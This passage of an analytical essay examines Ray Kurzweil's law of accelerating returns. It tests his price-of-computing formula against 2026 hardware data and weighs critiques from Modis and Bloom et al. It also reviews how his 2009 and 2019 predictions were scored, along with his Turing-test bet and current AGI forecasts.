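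Kurzweil defends the first assumption as conservative, because a better circuit and a better algorithm multiply each other's effects. The second assumption is much more doubtful. It requires that a computer twice as powerful always yields twice as much new knowledge a year, however much people already know. If the amount of new knowledge a year instead grows with the square root of computing power, W increases only with the square of time, and its percentage growth keeps slowing. Good's argument has the same gap, because he assumed that each gain in intelligence makes the next one easier.

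The fifth assumption can't hold forever either, because spending on computers can't keep outgrowing the whole economy. Once that spending levels off, N is constant and the double exponential becomes an ordinary exponential.

### A singularity without infinity

A double exponential is finite at every date, however steep it becomes, but some other equations have solutions that grow to infinity in a finite time. One is dW/dt = W², where knowledge, W, grows at a rate equal to its own square. If W starts at 1, the solution is W = 1/(1 − t). W reaches 2 at t = 1/2, 4 at t = 3/4 and 8 at t = 7/8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into the time before t = 1.

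Kurzweil considers this case in the appendix but does not adopt it. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy appear to be finite, and he thinks the trends so far match a double exponential, so his singularity is not a mathematical one. The writer Kevin Kelly criticised the idea in The Technium, his online book in progress. Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that the metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, beyond which it is difficult to see, and not to a point of infinity. He agreed that the singularity "is not a discrete event".

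Kurzweil's function for the rate of progress never breaks down, a point some critics have missed. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, explains the singularity as the point where the function does break down. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess tries to reduce the law to absurdity. He supposes that progress doubles in fourteen years, then in seven, then in three and a half, and calculates that after about 27 years a doubling would take eight hours. The equation dW/dt = W² produces this halving series. Kurzweil did write that another twenty years' worth of progress (at the pace of 2000) would take fourteen years and the next twenty only seven, but his rule that the pace doubles every decade does not keep halving the interval. By that rule, successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and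 the intervals never add up to a final date.

Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is the year in which a smooth curve passes a threshold he chose. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructed his reasoning. He took the computing power of all living human brains as 10²⁶ calculations a second. By the mid-2040s, he estimated, $1,000 would buy that much, and the world would be spending about $1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then have a billion times the capacity of humanity, which he judged a profound enough change to count as the singularity. AI Impacts could find no reason for choosing a billion times human capacity rather than equal capacity, which machines would reach in the early 2030s on the same figures.

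### The fitted formula and the price of computing in 2026

Kurzweil's evidence for the curve was a chart of 49 calculators and computers, from the machines that processed the 1890 US census to the personal computers of the late 1990s. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, reported that the speed a dollar could buy had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He fitted this formula to the data, where S is calculations per second for $1,000:

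S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

In 1900 the inner power equals 1, so S = 10^(6 − 11), or one calculation every 28 hours. In 2000 the inner power equals 3.4, so S = 10^(20.4 − 11), or about 2.5 billion calculations a second. The other values are calculated the same way.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 years |
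| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ (one human brain, by his estimate) | 11 months |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 10.5 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ (all human brains) | 8 months |
| 2100 | 2 × 10⁵⁸ | 4 months |

He estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second at each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. The appendix rounds this to 10¹⁶ for a simulation that reproduces what the brain does, and gives 10¹⁹ for one that imitates every neuron in detail. As with Moravec's estimate from the retina, even a large error changes the predicted dates by only a few years.

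According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations a second, or 1.4 × 10¹⁵ for $1,000. Taken at face value, that is about one-eightieth of what the formula gives for 2026. But the formula gives 1.4 × 10¹⁵ for early 2020, so hardware would be less than six years behind, which would be a very good result for a forecast that Kurzweil published in 2001.

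The comparison is less favorable once we consider the units. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may include fractions, and it takes more computation when the numbers have more digits. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) therefore compares chips by 32-bit operations, which are accurate to about seven decimal places, but notes that newer chips often offer faster, less precise formats. Epoch AI instead multiplies operations by their number of bits, so one 8-bit operation counts as eight bit-operations. If the chips use only 8-bit arithmetic, $1,000 buys about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the shortfall grows to more than 600-fold.

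Kurzweil's "calculation" is different again, and its meaning changes partway through his chart. For the twentieth century he plotted the speeds of actual machines. From 2000 onwards he assumed the simpler calculation that a neural network performs at each connection, which he reckoned to be at least 100 times cheaper than a conventional one. Engineers already design AI chips for neural-network arithmetic, so applying that factor of 100 to Epoch AI's figure would count the discount twice, although it would make the forecast almost exactly right.

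Adjusting for inflation helps Kurzweil a little, since $1,000 in 2000 was worth nearly $1,900 in 2025. But Epoch AI's method overstates how much computing power a dollar buys, because it uses the peak speed on the specification sheet and leaves out the cost of the rest of the server. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) also compares the old forecast with price data from Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and finds the data about a hundredfold below the 10¹⁶ he had expected for 2023.

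Comparing rates of growth avoids most of the trouble over units. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 chip of 2025 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016. The formula predicts more than a 700-fold improvement over those nine years. Actual performance per dollar doubled about every 1.7 years over that period. Epoch AI finds the same pace for all AI chips sold since 2023, though progress was nearly flat until mid-2024 and very fast afterwards. By now, the formula requires a doubling every ten or eleven months.

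This is the most damaging result for the law in its full form. Computing has grown exponentially for more than a century, but Kurzweil added the claim that the doubling time keeps shrinking. On these figures, it is longer now than when he made that claim.

Kurzweil is more cautious in the main text of his book than in its appendix. According to AI Impacts, he predicts in the main text that $1,000 will not buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second until the early 2030s. If Epoch AI's trend continued, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ bit-operations a second by about 2036, but not 10²⁶ until the late 2080s.

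The formula is also open to the objection that Kurzweil raised against infinite growth, because finite matter rules out a lasting double exponential as well as dW/dt = W². In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Kurzweil's curve passes that figure around 2090. By 2100, $1,000 would have to buy more than 40,000 tonnes of matter, all of it computing at the physical limit. Yet he wrote in 2001 that, according to his models, we would not approach such limits this century.

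### A chain of S-curves

Kurzweil knew that no single technology improves exponentially for ever. Each one follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as the method nears its limit. He claims that a new method then takes over. In computing, relays replaced mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes replaced relays, transistors replaced tubes, and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, describes only the fifth method in the chain.

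Kurzweil also explained why the next method tends to arrive in time. When progress slows, money moves into research on alternatives, and the successor is usually already selling in a small market. By around 1960, when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes without losing the vacuum, transistors were selling well in portable radios. He expected the sixth method to be circuits built in three dimensions.

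Theodore Modis, a physicist who fits S-curves to many kinds of trends, thinks that the chain has a ceiling as well. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) starts from the equation that biologists use for rabbits in a fenced field. The population grows in proportion to both its present size and the room that remains, so growth looks exponential at first but stops as the room runs out. Modis argues that a series of small S-curves usually adds up to one large S-curve. Chemists, for example, discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until none were left.

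Kurzweil and Modis both accept that computing has a physical limit, but they disagree about how far away it is. Modis thought it was close. He estimated that US oil production, transistors and world population had each reached between 7 and 13 per cent of their eventual ceiling when they began to have a serious effect on society. If today's trends are at that stage, they can grow by a factor of fourteen at most. The argument is weak because "serious effect" is a subjective test, as Modis admits, and nothing connects when people notice a technology with the physical limits on it.

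His S-curve forecasts also went badly. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold before levelling off. His latest data point, Intel's Poulson processor, had about 3 billion. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale ten years later, has 80 billion. The H100 is a larger chip of a different kind, but size explains only a small part of the difference.

Modis's forecast for the internet failed more clearly. He declared that the "Internet rush" was over and put the ceiling on use at 72 per cent of people in the United States and not much above 67 per cent in the European Union. Elsewhere, he expected use to grow from 18 per cent to a ceiling of 33 per cent in ten years. He was sure that Africa, China and India would eventually produce another large wave, but only after about a decade of slow growth. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that about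 two-thirds of the world's population was online by 2022, including roughly nine in ten Americans and Europeans. Those two groups make up a tenth of humanity, so the figure for everyone else must have been over 60 per cent.

Modis had assumed that people in poorer countries would have to wait for infrastructure, but many went online with cheap mobile phones. This new method took over before growth on the old one had ended, much as we would expect from Kurzweil's chain.

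A more general problem with Modis's method is that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so nobody can use data from that part to work out how high the ceiling is. Modis uses this fact against Kurzweil, but it counts equally against his own ceilings. For example, the S-curve he fitted to population in the twentieth century levels off during the twenty-first, but the one he fitted to the past 2,000 years rises to a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in about the year 2700. (He also says that population had reached 23 per cent of that ceiling, which cannot be right for six billion people.)

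In a reply to Modis in the same volume, Kurzweil complained that Modis had borrowed the point about S-curves from Kurzweil's book and then attacked him for ignoring it. He said the law covers only the basic measures of information technology, such as calculations per second per dollar, and does not imply that every exponential continues forever. The number of internet users is not a basic measure, he argued, because "the number of people doing anything is going to saturate", and neither is the number of transistors on a chip. He said car accidents, AIDS cases and gross domestic product (GDP) are unrelated to the law. He saw no slowdown in the relevant measure in data up to 2008, and he thought the laws of physics left room for it to improve trillions of times further.

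Most of this reply is fair, and its point about physical limits is better founded than anything in Modis's argument about ceilings. But in 2001 Kurzweil applied the law to "all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process". In a long section of the same essay on the double exponential growth of the economy, he called economists' models fundamentally flawed and argued that stock prices should triple. By 2012 he was treating GDP as irrelevant.

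The narrower law, which covers only information technology, is easier to defend, partly because it excludes cases where progress stalled. Trains were faster than horses, aeroplanes were faster than trains, and jets were faster than propeller planes, yet passengers travel no faster today than on the jets of seventy years ago. A defender of the law can correctly reply that transport is not an information technology, but then the four successful transitions in computing are evidence only about computing and can't support a law of technology in general.

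### Eighteen times the researchers

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested something close to Kurzweil's second assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They compared how fast a technology improved with how much research went into it. The number of transistors on a chip had grown by about 35 per cent a year since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace took more than eighteen times as much research effort by 2014 as it had at the start. Research productivity, the improvement per researcher, had therefore fallen by about 7 per cent a year. They found that research productivity had also fallen in medicine and in work on crop yields, and estimated that it halves about every thirteen years for the US economy as a whole.

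In Kurzweil's seventh step, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to resources. If "resources" means research effort, eighteen times the effort should have made chips improve about eighteen times as fast, but they improved at the same rate as before. Kurzweil could object that he meant spending on computing rather than on researchers, and that he doesn't accept transistors as a basic measure.

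His own formula has the same problem. In the fitted curve, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, or about 1.2 per cent a year. According to the seventh step, only resources change the growth rate, so they must grow at exactly the same pace. But spending on computing grew far faster. Kurzweil expected it to rise roughly tenfold between 2005 and 2030, which is nearly 10 per cent a year. Resources growing that quickly would produce a curve with the same general shape as the one that fits his data, but much steeper, so the mechanism he proposed cannot have produced the numbers he fitted.

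The obvious fix is to assume that each extra dollar or researcher adds less than the last, as Bloom and his colleagues found. Exponential growth can still continue for a long time if resources grow fast enough to compensate, as they did for chips for over forty years. People cannot keep multiplying the number of researchers by eighteen every few decades, but machines might do the research. In 2004 Kurzweil expected acceleration to continue once technology "takes full control of its own progression". At that point, his law depends on the same unproven step as Good's intelligence explosion.

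### From chips to a universe that wakes up

After fitting a curve to computers, Kurzweil extended the claim in stages, starting with other information technologies. He had measurements of memory capacity, communication speed, the number of computers connected to the internet and the cost of sequencing DNA. These series are shorter than the one for computing and have their own doubling times, but each can be checked.

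Kurzweil's measurements don't cover technology as a whole. He says that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Nobody has measured this progress, and there is no unit for it. The figure follows from the assumption that the rate keeps doubling. If it doubles every ten years, a century contains about 15,000 years' worth of progress, and letting the doubling speed up brings the total closer to 20,000.

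Productivity, or economic output for a given amount of work, is a rough substitute for such a measure, and it does not show the acceleration Kurzweil describes. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that US productivity rose by 112 per cent between 1950 and 1984 but only 73 per cent between 1985 and 2019. Kurzweil argued that official statistics miss much of the improvement in quality. They probably do, but his claim would hold only if they missed much more of it in the later period.

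Kurzweil next extended the law to biological evolution. He defined order as information that fits a purpose, which for living things is survival, and concluded that order grows exponentially because evolution builds on the order it has already produced. The conclusion doesn't follow, since a process can build on its own results and still slow down. It would also be hard to test, because he offers no way to measure how much better a whale fits its purpose than a bacterium does.

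Kurzweil used a chart of milestones instead of a measurement. The milestones, such as the first cells, the first mammals, agriculture and the computer, come closer and closer together. Many of the dates came from Modis, who acknowledges their weaknesses. One of Modis's sources gave no dates, so he supplied them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Modis also raises the possibility that the acceleration is an illusion, because people remember more events from recent times. For example, a friend had told him that Facebook belonged on the list.

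Modis extended the exponential trend in his milestones to forecast new ones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and infinite change a few years later. He revisited the forecast in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* and reported that none of these milestones had appeared. That is his judgement, and someone else might count the deep neural networks of the 2010s as one.

Kurzweil rejects any attempt to extend his milestone chart. Its horizontal axis counts years before the present on a scale that never reaches zero, so the line seems to run towards "now" no matter when someone draws it. By his own account, the chart shows only that change has sped up, and it can't supply a date.

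The last stage takes in the whole cosmos. *The Singularity Is Near* divides history into six epochs:

1. physics and chemistry
2. biology
3. brains
4. technology
5. the merger of human intelligence with technology
6. the universe waking up

In the sixth epoch, intelligence spreads outwards from the Earth and turns "dumb matter into smart matter", much as in Moravec's Mind Fire. In the 2001 essay, it expands at the speed of light, or faster if there is a way round that limit, then overcomes gravity and makes the universe it wants. There are no data on this epoch, and the fifth has hardly begun.

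Kurzweil calls this outcome the goal of the singularity and calls evolution the purpose of life. He writes that evolution moves "inexorably toward our conception of God" but never quite arrives. This is the part of his work that best fits Geraci's comparison with apocalypses. But Kurzweil anticipated the charge that faith drove his forecast. He insists that destiny and spiritual quest are observations about the end result, not the basis for his predictions. He bases those predictions on the growth of technology, which competition drives, so that we "would have to repeal capitalism" to stop it.

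Kurzweil's defence works for the price of computing, which anyone can check without sharing his view of God. It is less convincing for the universe, where there is no trend to support it. Bess objects more broadly that nobody can confirm or refute a story in which history unfolds towards a fixed goal, like an acorn growing into an oak, because nobody can stand outside history and see the whole of it. He adds that the story nearly ended in nuclear war in October 1962. Kurzweil took such dangers seriously. His 2001 essay warns of engineered diseases and self-copying machines, though he expected the constructive uses of technology to win.

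The cosmic story has one consequence that astronomers can look for, so Bess goes too far in saying that nothing could count against it. If any species that invents computers fills its surroundings with intelligence within a few centuries and then spreads at close to the speed of light, older civilisations ought to be conspicuous. Astronomers have found none. Kurzweil considered whether they might be too far away or hiding, and concluded that there are probably no others and that "we are in the lead". He may be right, but the sky would look just as empty if civilisations were common and none ever reached the sixth epoch. In that case, the empty sky would be evidence against the law.

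## Kurzweil's dated predictions and how they were scored

Kurzweil made hundreds of dated predictions. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, including details such as computers worn as earrings and what schoolteachers would do all day. 2009 and 2019 have now passed. Kurzweil and several groups of readers have checked his predictions, and their scores for the 2009 chapter as a whole range from 30 to 94 per cent.

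### Kurzweil marks his own work

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 and that it was unfair to pick out seven. By his count, 89 were entirely correct and another 13 were "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. That makes 102 out of 108, or 94 per cent.

By October, Kurzweil had gone through the chapter again and counted differently. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he rates 115 of 147 predictions as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 per cent.

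The number of wrong predictions is low largely because of the category "partially correct". For example, Kurzweil predicted that people would create the majority of text by dictating it to a computer. He marks this partially correct because a dictation app became popular on the iPhone in December 2009. But he concedes that dictation did not produce the majority of text, so the prediction was false as worded.

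His defence of "essentially correct" is better. He says his critics expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries, so a miss of a few years supports him. This is reasonable for some of the hardware. He expected a top supercomputer to perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, and IBM delivered one in 2012. But many of the other technologies already existed in laboratories in 1999, and most engineers expected them to go on sale eventually, so his predictions about them added little beyond the dates.

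### Nine volunteers and 172 statements

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted people other than Kurzweil to score the predictions. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he split the chapter on 2009 into 172 statements and looked for volunteers on two online forums. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each received the statements in a different random order and rated as many as they liked on a five-point scale from true to false.

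Armstrong gave Kurzweil's predictions until 2011 to come true, and he told the volunteers not to mark a statement down for being trivial. But they had to read vague words such as "routinely" as somebody in 1999 would have read them, and they were not to give ambiguous predictions the benefit of the doubt. His test was whether a person who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it.

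The nine volunteers made 531 judgements, including 146 of "true" and 82 of "weakly true". Armstrong reports these two categories together as 42 per cent of the total, though the raw counts come to 43. One volunteer rated all 172 statements, supplying a third of the judgements, but averaging by person instead of by judgement changes the result by only about one percentage point.

A second group, from the volunteering website Youtopia, was much harsher. It rated 30 per cent of the statements true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false. These volunteers chose which statements to judge, which makes their result less reliable. Armstrong had also left out the instruction to judge each statement separately. Someone who had just rejected one claim about virtual reality may therefore have marked down the next one too, although nobody has checked whether this explains the gap between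 the groups.

Even people who scored the same passages disagreed. Before recruiting anyone, Armstrong had picked ten paragraphs at random and judged five of them more or less true. A reader who scored the same ten gave Kurzweil 10 to 20 per cent, because he counted a paragraph as correct only if every part of it was right, while Armstrong accepted paragraphs that were mostly right.

These scores depend so heavily on the marker that asking for Kurzweil's true percentage makes little sense, but none of the outside assessors came anywhere near 86 per cent. Armstrong called him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

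### How to count a dozen computers

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would "typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", linked by a local network. Two honest people could score this prediction very differently.

| Words | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| "typically" | Most people | Many people, and soon more |
| "a dozen computers" | Twelve separate devices | Twelve processors, with several in one device |
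| "on and around their bodies" | In clothes, pockets and bags | Anywhere within reach, including the desk |
| linked by a network | The devices exchange data with one another | Each device can connect to something |

On the strict reading, the prediction was plainly false, since a typical American in 2009 carried a mobile phone and perhaps a music player. Kurzweil takes the lenient reading. He imagines somebody at a desk with a phone, a camera, an iPod, a wireless headset, a notebook computer and a printer, and observes that many such devices contain more than one computer, which brings his count to "close to a dozen". He adds that chips with several cores, each of which he counts as a computer, will take people past twelve very soon, and he marks the prediction essentially correct.

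John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, found a good test for such readings, which is to check whether they were already true when Kurzweil made the prediction. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), he discusses a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. If Kurzweil only meant that phones and other small devices would take over much of what computers did, Rennie argues, this had already happened, and some of the audience probably had such devices in their pockets. The prediction of a dozen computers fails the same test if every processor counts as a computer. An office desk in 1999 might have held a PC, a printer, a modem and a telephone, and the PC's keyboard and disk drive had their own processors, so the count was already much of the way to twelve ten years before the predicted date.

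Rennie also noticed that Kurzweil tends to join a safe claim to a doubtful one. Kurzweil correctly predicted that personal computers would come in many shapes and sizes, but wrongly added that they would commonly be embedded in rings and earrings. The score then depends on how the marker divides the sentence. In another passage, Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel but said that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list treats these as two statements, and one of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil half marks even though nobody had built the intelligent roads.

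### The year 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's chapter on 2019, which he divided into 105 statements. Of 46 volunteers, 34 returned ratings. Twenty-four rated every statement and the other ten rated about 56 each on average, making 3,078 judgements in all. The technology news site Slashdot published the totals, which add up to 101 per cent because of rounding.

| Verdict | 2009 (nine volunteers) | 2019 (34 volunteers) |
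|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

The comparison is a little unfair to Kurzweil, because the volunteers were mostly different people and he got no two-year grace period this time. But twenty years is a much longer forecast than ten, and we would expect accuracy to fall steeply if he could predict some way ahead but not far.

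The assessors who rated each statement agreed completely on only five, and they marked all five false. These concerned virtual reality and similar technology, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. The outcomes of such statements are linked, because none of them can come true unless people adopt the equipment. The 105 statements therefore contain far fewer than 105 independent predictions, and recruiting more assessors would not change that.

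Kurzweil's best-scoring prediction was that a human underclass would still be an issue. His second-best, which was more impressive, was that people would protect their privacy with almost unbreakable encryption while databases recorded nearly everything they did, and that privacy would remain a major political issue.

Many of the failed predictions could still come true. Once a technology is cheap and widespread, it usually stays that way, so a statement that was false in 2019 may become true later and remain true. Armstrong suggested scoring the list again in 2029, in case Kurzweil was ten years too optimistic, and in 2039, in case everything takes twice as long as he thought. This would help show how far off his timing was, but a better score in 2039 would not vindicate him, because the score of such a list tends to rise over time whoever wrote it.

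Two of the statements arguably came true within months. Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, and for a while in 2020 they did, because of the pandemic. Schools and offices could have done much of this years earlier, but people preferred to meet in person. The law of accelerating returns describes what machines can do for a given price and does not cover whether people will want them to do it.

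### Compared with whom?

Armstrong points out that even 30 per cent is far better than chance, but that comparison is not very informative, because there are endless ways to be wrong about the future and nobody makes predictions at random. It would be more useful to compare Kurzweil's predictions with those of other well-informed people writing in 1999. Armstrong suspects that most of them would have predicted 2019 much less accurately, but he had no such predictions to score.

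In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu scored several futurists' predictions, which allows a rough comparison. He rated 7 per cent of Kurzweil's predictions accurate, using a list from Wikipedia, compared with 3 per cent for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10 per cent for the business futurist Patrick Dixon. By Luu's scoring, Kurzweil is fairly typical for a futurist. The 7 per cent is not comparable with the volunteers' 43 per cent, because Luu used a different list and was the only scorer.

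Luu also gave a perfect score to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bets against other people's dramatic claims. Caplan's method is very good for making correct predictions, but it would never have produced Kurzweil's prediction about privacy. None of these exercises measured how hard the predictions were, so the percentages they report as correct mean little.

### Dates that moved and dates that stayed

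Luu's more serious complaint is that Kurzweil rounds figures up until they fit his model. Luu's main example is lifespan. In *Where will technology lead us*, Kurzweil (2002) said that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life every year and would be adding more than a year every year within ten years, so people who lived until then could in principle go on living indefinitely. Luu puts the actual gain at the time at about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. American life expectancy rose by about a year and a half between 2001 and 2023.

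In 2002, Kurzweil predicted that by 2012 science would give back a full year of life for every year lived. He still expected this in an October 2025 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but by roughly 2032. He has also pushed back his prediction about nanobots, robots no bigger than blood cells. In 2002 he expected billions of them to be travelling through the brain's capillaries by 2029, but he now expects them in the 2030s.

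In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and people to merge with machines in the singularity by 2045. He called the 2029 date conservative in an interview with the *Observer* that June. He said AI would by then match the most skilled people in most respects, though it might need a few more years to write Oscar-winning screenplays, for example. Because of the qualifier "in most respects", he could count the prediction as correct even if AI still fell short in some areas.

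If 2029 turns out to be right, Kurzweil will deserve credit for a date he first published in 1999, when Moravec was predicting 2040. But he expected researchers to get there by reverse engineering the human brain, according to IEEE Spectrum's 2010 summary of his view. Companies have instead made most of their progress by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data. Still, he was closer than many of his critics in expecting neural networks to become important and cheap computing power to advance AI.

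Kurzweil's 2045 date is much harder to test. In 2005, his threshold was a billion times the capacity of all human brains. In 2024, he told the *Observer* that we would expand our intelligence a millionfold by 2045. These may be different quantities, and the second has no unit, so it is hard to see how a measurement in 2045 could distinguish a millionfold increase from a 10,000-fold one.

### Twenty thousand dollars

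In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. It was the first wager on the Long Bets website. The $20,000 stake will go, with interest, to a foundation that the winner chooses.

In a Turing test, judges exchange typed messages with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. The two men agreed on a demanding version:

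1. Three judges each interview one computer and three people, for two hours apiece.
2. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
3. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

Kapor argued that human beings have bodies and learn from living in them, so judges would eventually detect a machine that had only read about human life. This argument looked stronger in 2002 than it does now. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported an experiment in which judges talked to a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. The bet is still open, because those conversations lasted only five minutes and a careful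 judge can ask far more awkward questions in the two hours that the bet allows.

The terms set a good example for making predictions because they settle in advance what will count and who will decide, which prevents Kurzweil from judging his own prediction. He weakened them a little in 2010 when he described a film he was making, in which a program fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He agrees that Kapor would win the money in that case, but says his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct". According to Kurzweil, Kapor thinks the prediction is off by centuries, if a machine ever passes at all, but the bet commits Kapor only to the claim that no machine will pass by 2029.

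### Where other forecasters stand in 2026

Kurzweil's date no longer looks eccentric. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, collects predictions for more than one definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. On 26 July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters gave a median date of August 2028 for "weakly general AI". To qualify, a single system must pass a fairly easy Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a test of common-sense language, and learn an old video game quickly. For the "first general AI system", about 1,900 forecasters gave a median date of October 2032. Under this harder definition, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test, score highly on academic and programming questions, and be able to assemble a model car from written instructions.

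The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates from its panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defined AGI as AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If it does arrive by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Together, the experts' two figures imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

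Kurzweil's date of 2029 falls between the two Metaculus dates and about twenty years before the panel's. Much of that twenty-year gap probably comes from the word "every", since a system could pass Kapor's test and still be worse than a good actuary or patent lawyer. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Other people's forecasts are weak evidence that Kurzweil is right, but they do show that someone can arrive at a date like his without believing in a law of accelerating returns.

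### Dates, numbers and a prize

Kurzweil differs from the prophet William Miller in what he based his calculations on. Both men gave dates and numbers, and both calculated them sincerely. Anyone can look up the price of a computer and find that Kurzweil's curve was too steep, but nobody could check whether Miller had understood the Book of Daniel until the day he predicted arrived. Kurzweil has also let other people judge one of his central predictions, with money at stake.

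In other respects he is closer to the prophets. His destination stays the same whichever of his predictions along the way fail, and he nearly always scores himself favourably. He also offers readers the chance to escape death. In 2002 he advised his audience to "take care of yourself the old-fashioned way for just a little while longer", so that they would live to see it. Kurzweil turned 78 in February 2026. He will be 84 in 2032, when he expects science to start outpacing ageing, and 97 in 2045, so he has an obvious reason to hope the dates do not slip any further.

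Kevin Kelly, who criticised the singularity in *The Technium*, has suggested that people generally place the great transformation just before they would otherwise die. In 2012, Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea on a collection of dated AI predictions and found little support for it. Kurzweil's age is a reason to check his lifespan figures carefully, as Luu did, but it doesn't show that he based his dates on when he expected to die.

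The writer George Gilder described Kurzweil's views as a substitute vision for people who have lost their faith. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil grants that there are at least apparent similarities, but says he was never looking for an alternative to religion and began tracking technology because, as an inventor, he wanted to know when to launch his products. He sees accepting the singularity as a matter of understanding, not faith. He also says that a principal role of religion has been to rationalise death as a good thing, which he thinks will be unnecessary once technology can prevent death.

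The account of Kurzweil's career is believable, and he did build the products, but it explains only where his ideas came from, not whether they are right. The way he treats his failures is a better reason for the comparison. His own defence, that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, weakens his case, because an investor in a mistimed product would not have accepted that the launch was essentially correct. Rennie remarked that anyone who had launched a business in 1999 counting on self-driving cars or automatic phone translation by 2009 could have been in trouble.

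### When the day comes and nothing happens

Many people's idea of what believers do when a prophecy fails comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would destroy much of the country on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter sent observers to join the group in secret. According to the book, the saucers did not come, and Martin then said she had received a message that the group's faith had saved the world. Members who had avoided publicity now rang newspapers and looked for converts. Festinger explained this as an attempt to reduce cognitive dissonance, his term for the discomfort of holding a belief that the facts contradict. He thought the belief would feel true again if members could persuade other people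 of it.

The best-known evidence that a failed prophecy makes believers preach harder has been discredited, so it can't support applying that theory to Kurzweil's readers. Thomas Kelly examined newly unsealed papers from the study and published his findings in 2025 as *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*. He found that the group had been looking for converts well before the prophecy failed, and that it soon broke up afterwards and largely gave up its beliefs. The observers had also interfered by inventing psychic messages, and Riecken, whom the group took for a spiritual authority, later admitted that he had helped to bring about the climax. Kelly's findings do not refute cognitive dissonance in general, which psychologists have studied in many other ways.

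The Millerites are a better comparison because nobody was secretly influencing them. Many left after the Great Disappointment of 1844. One group, which grew into the Seventh-day Adventist Church, decided that the date had been right but the event wrong, and that Christ had begun a new work in heaven, where nobody could see it. Kurzweil defended his prediction in a similar but milder way, claiming that computers had disappeared by 2010 in a sense most people had failed to notice.

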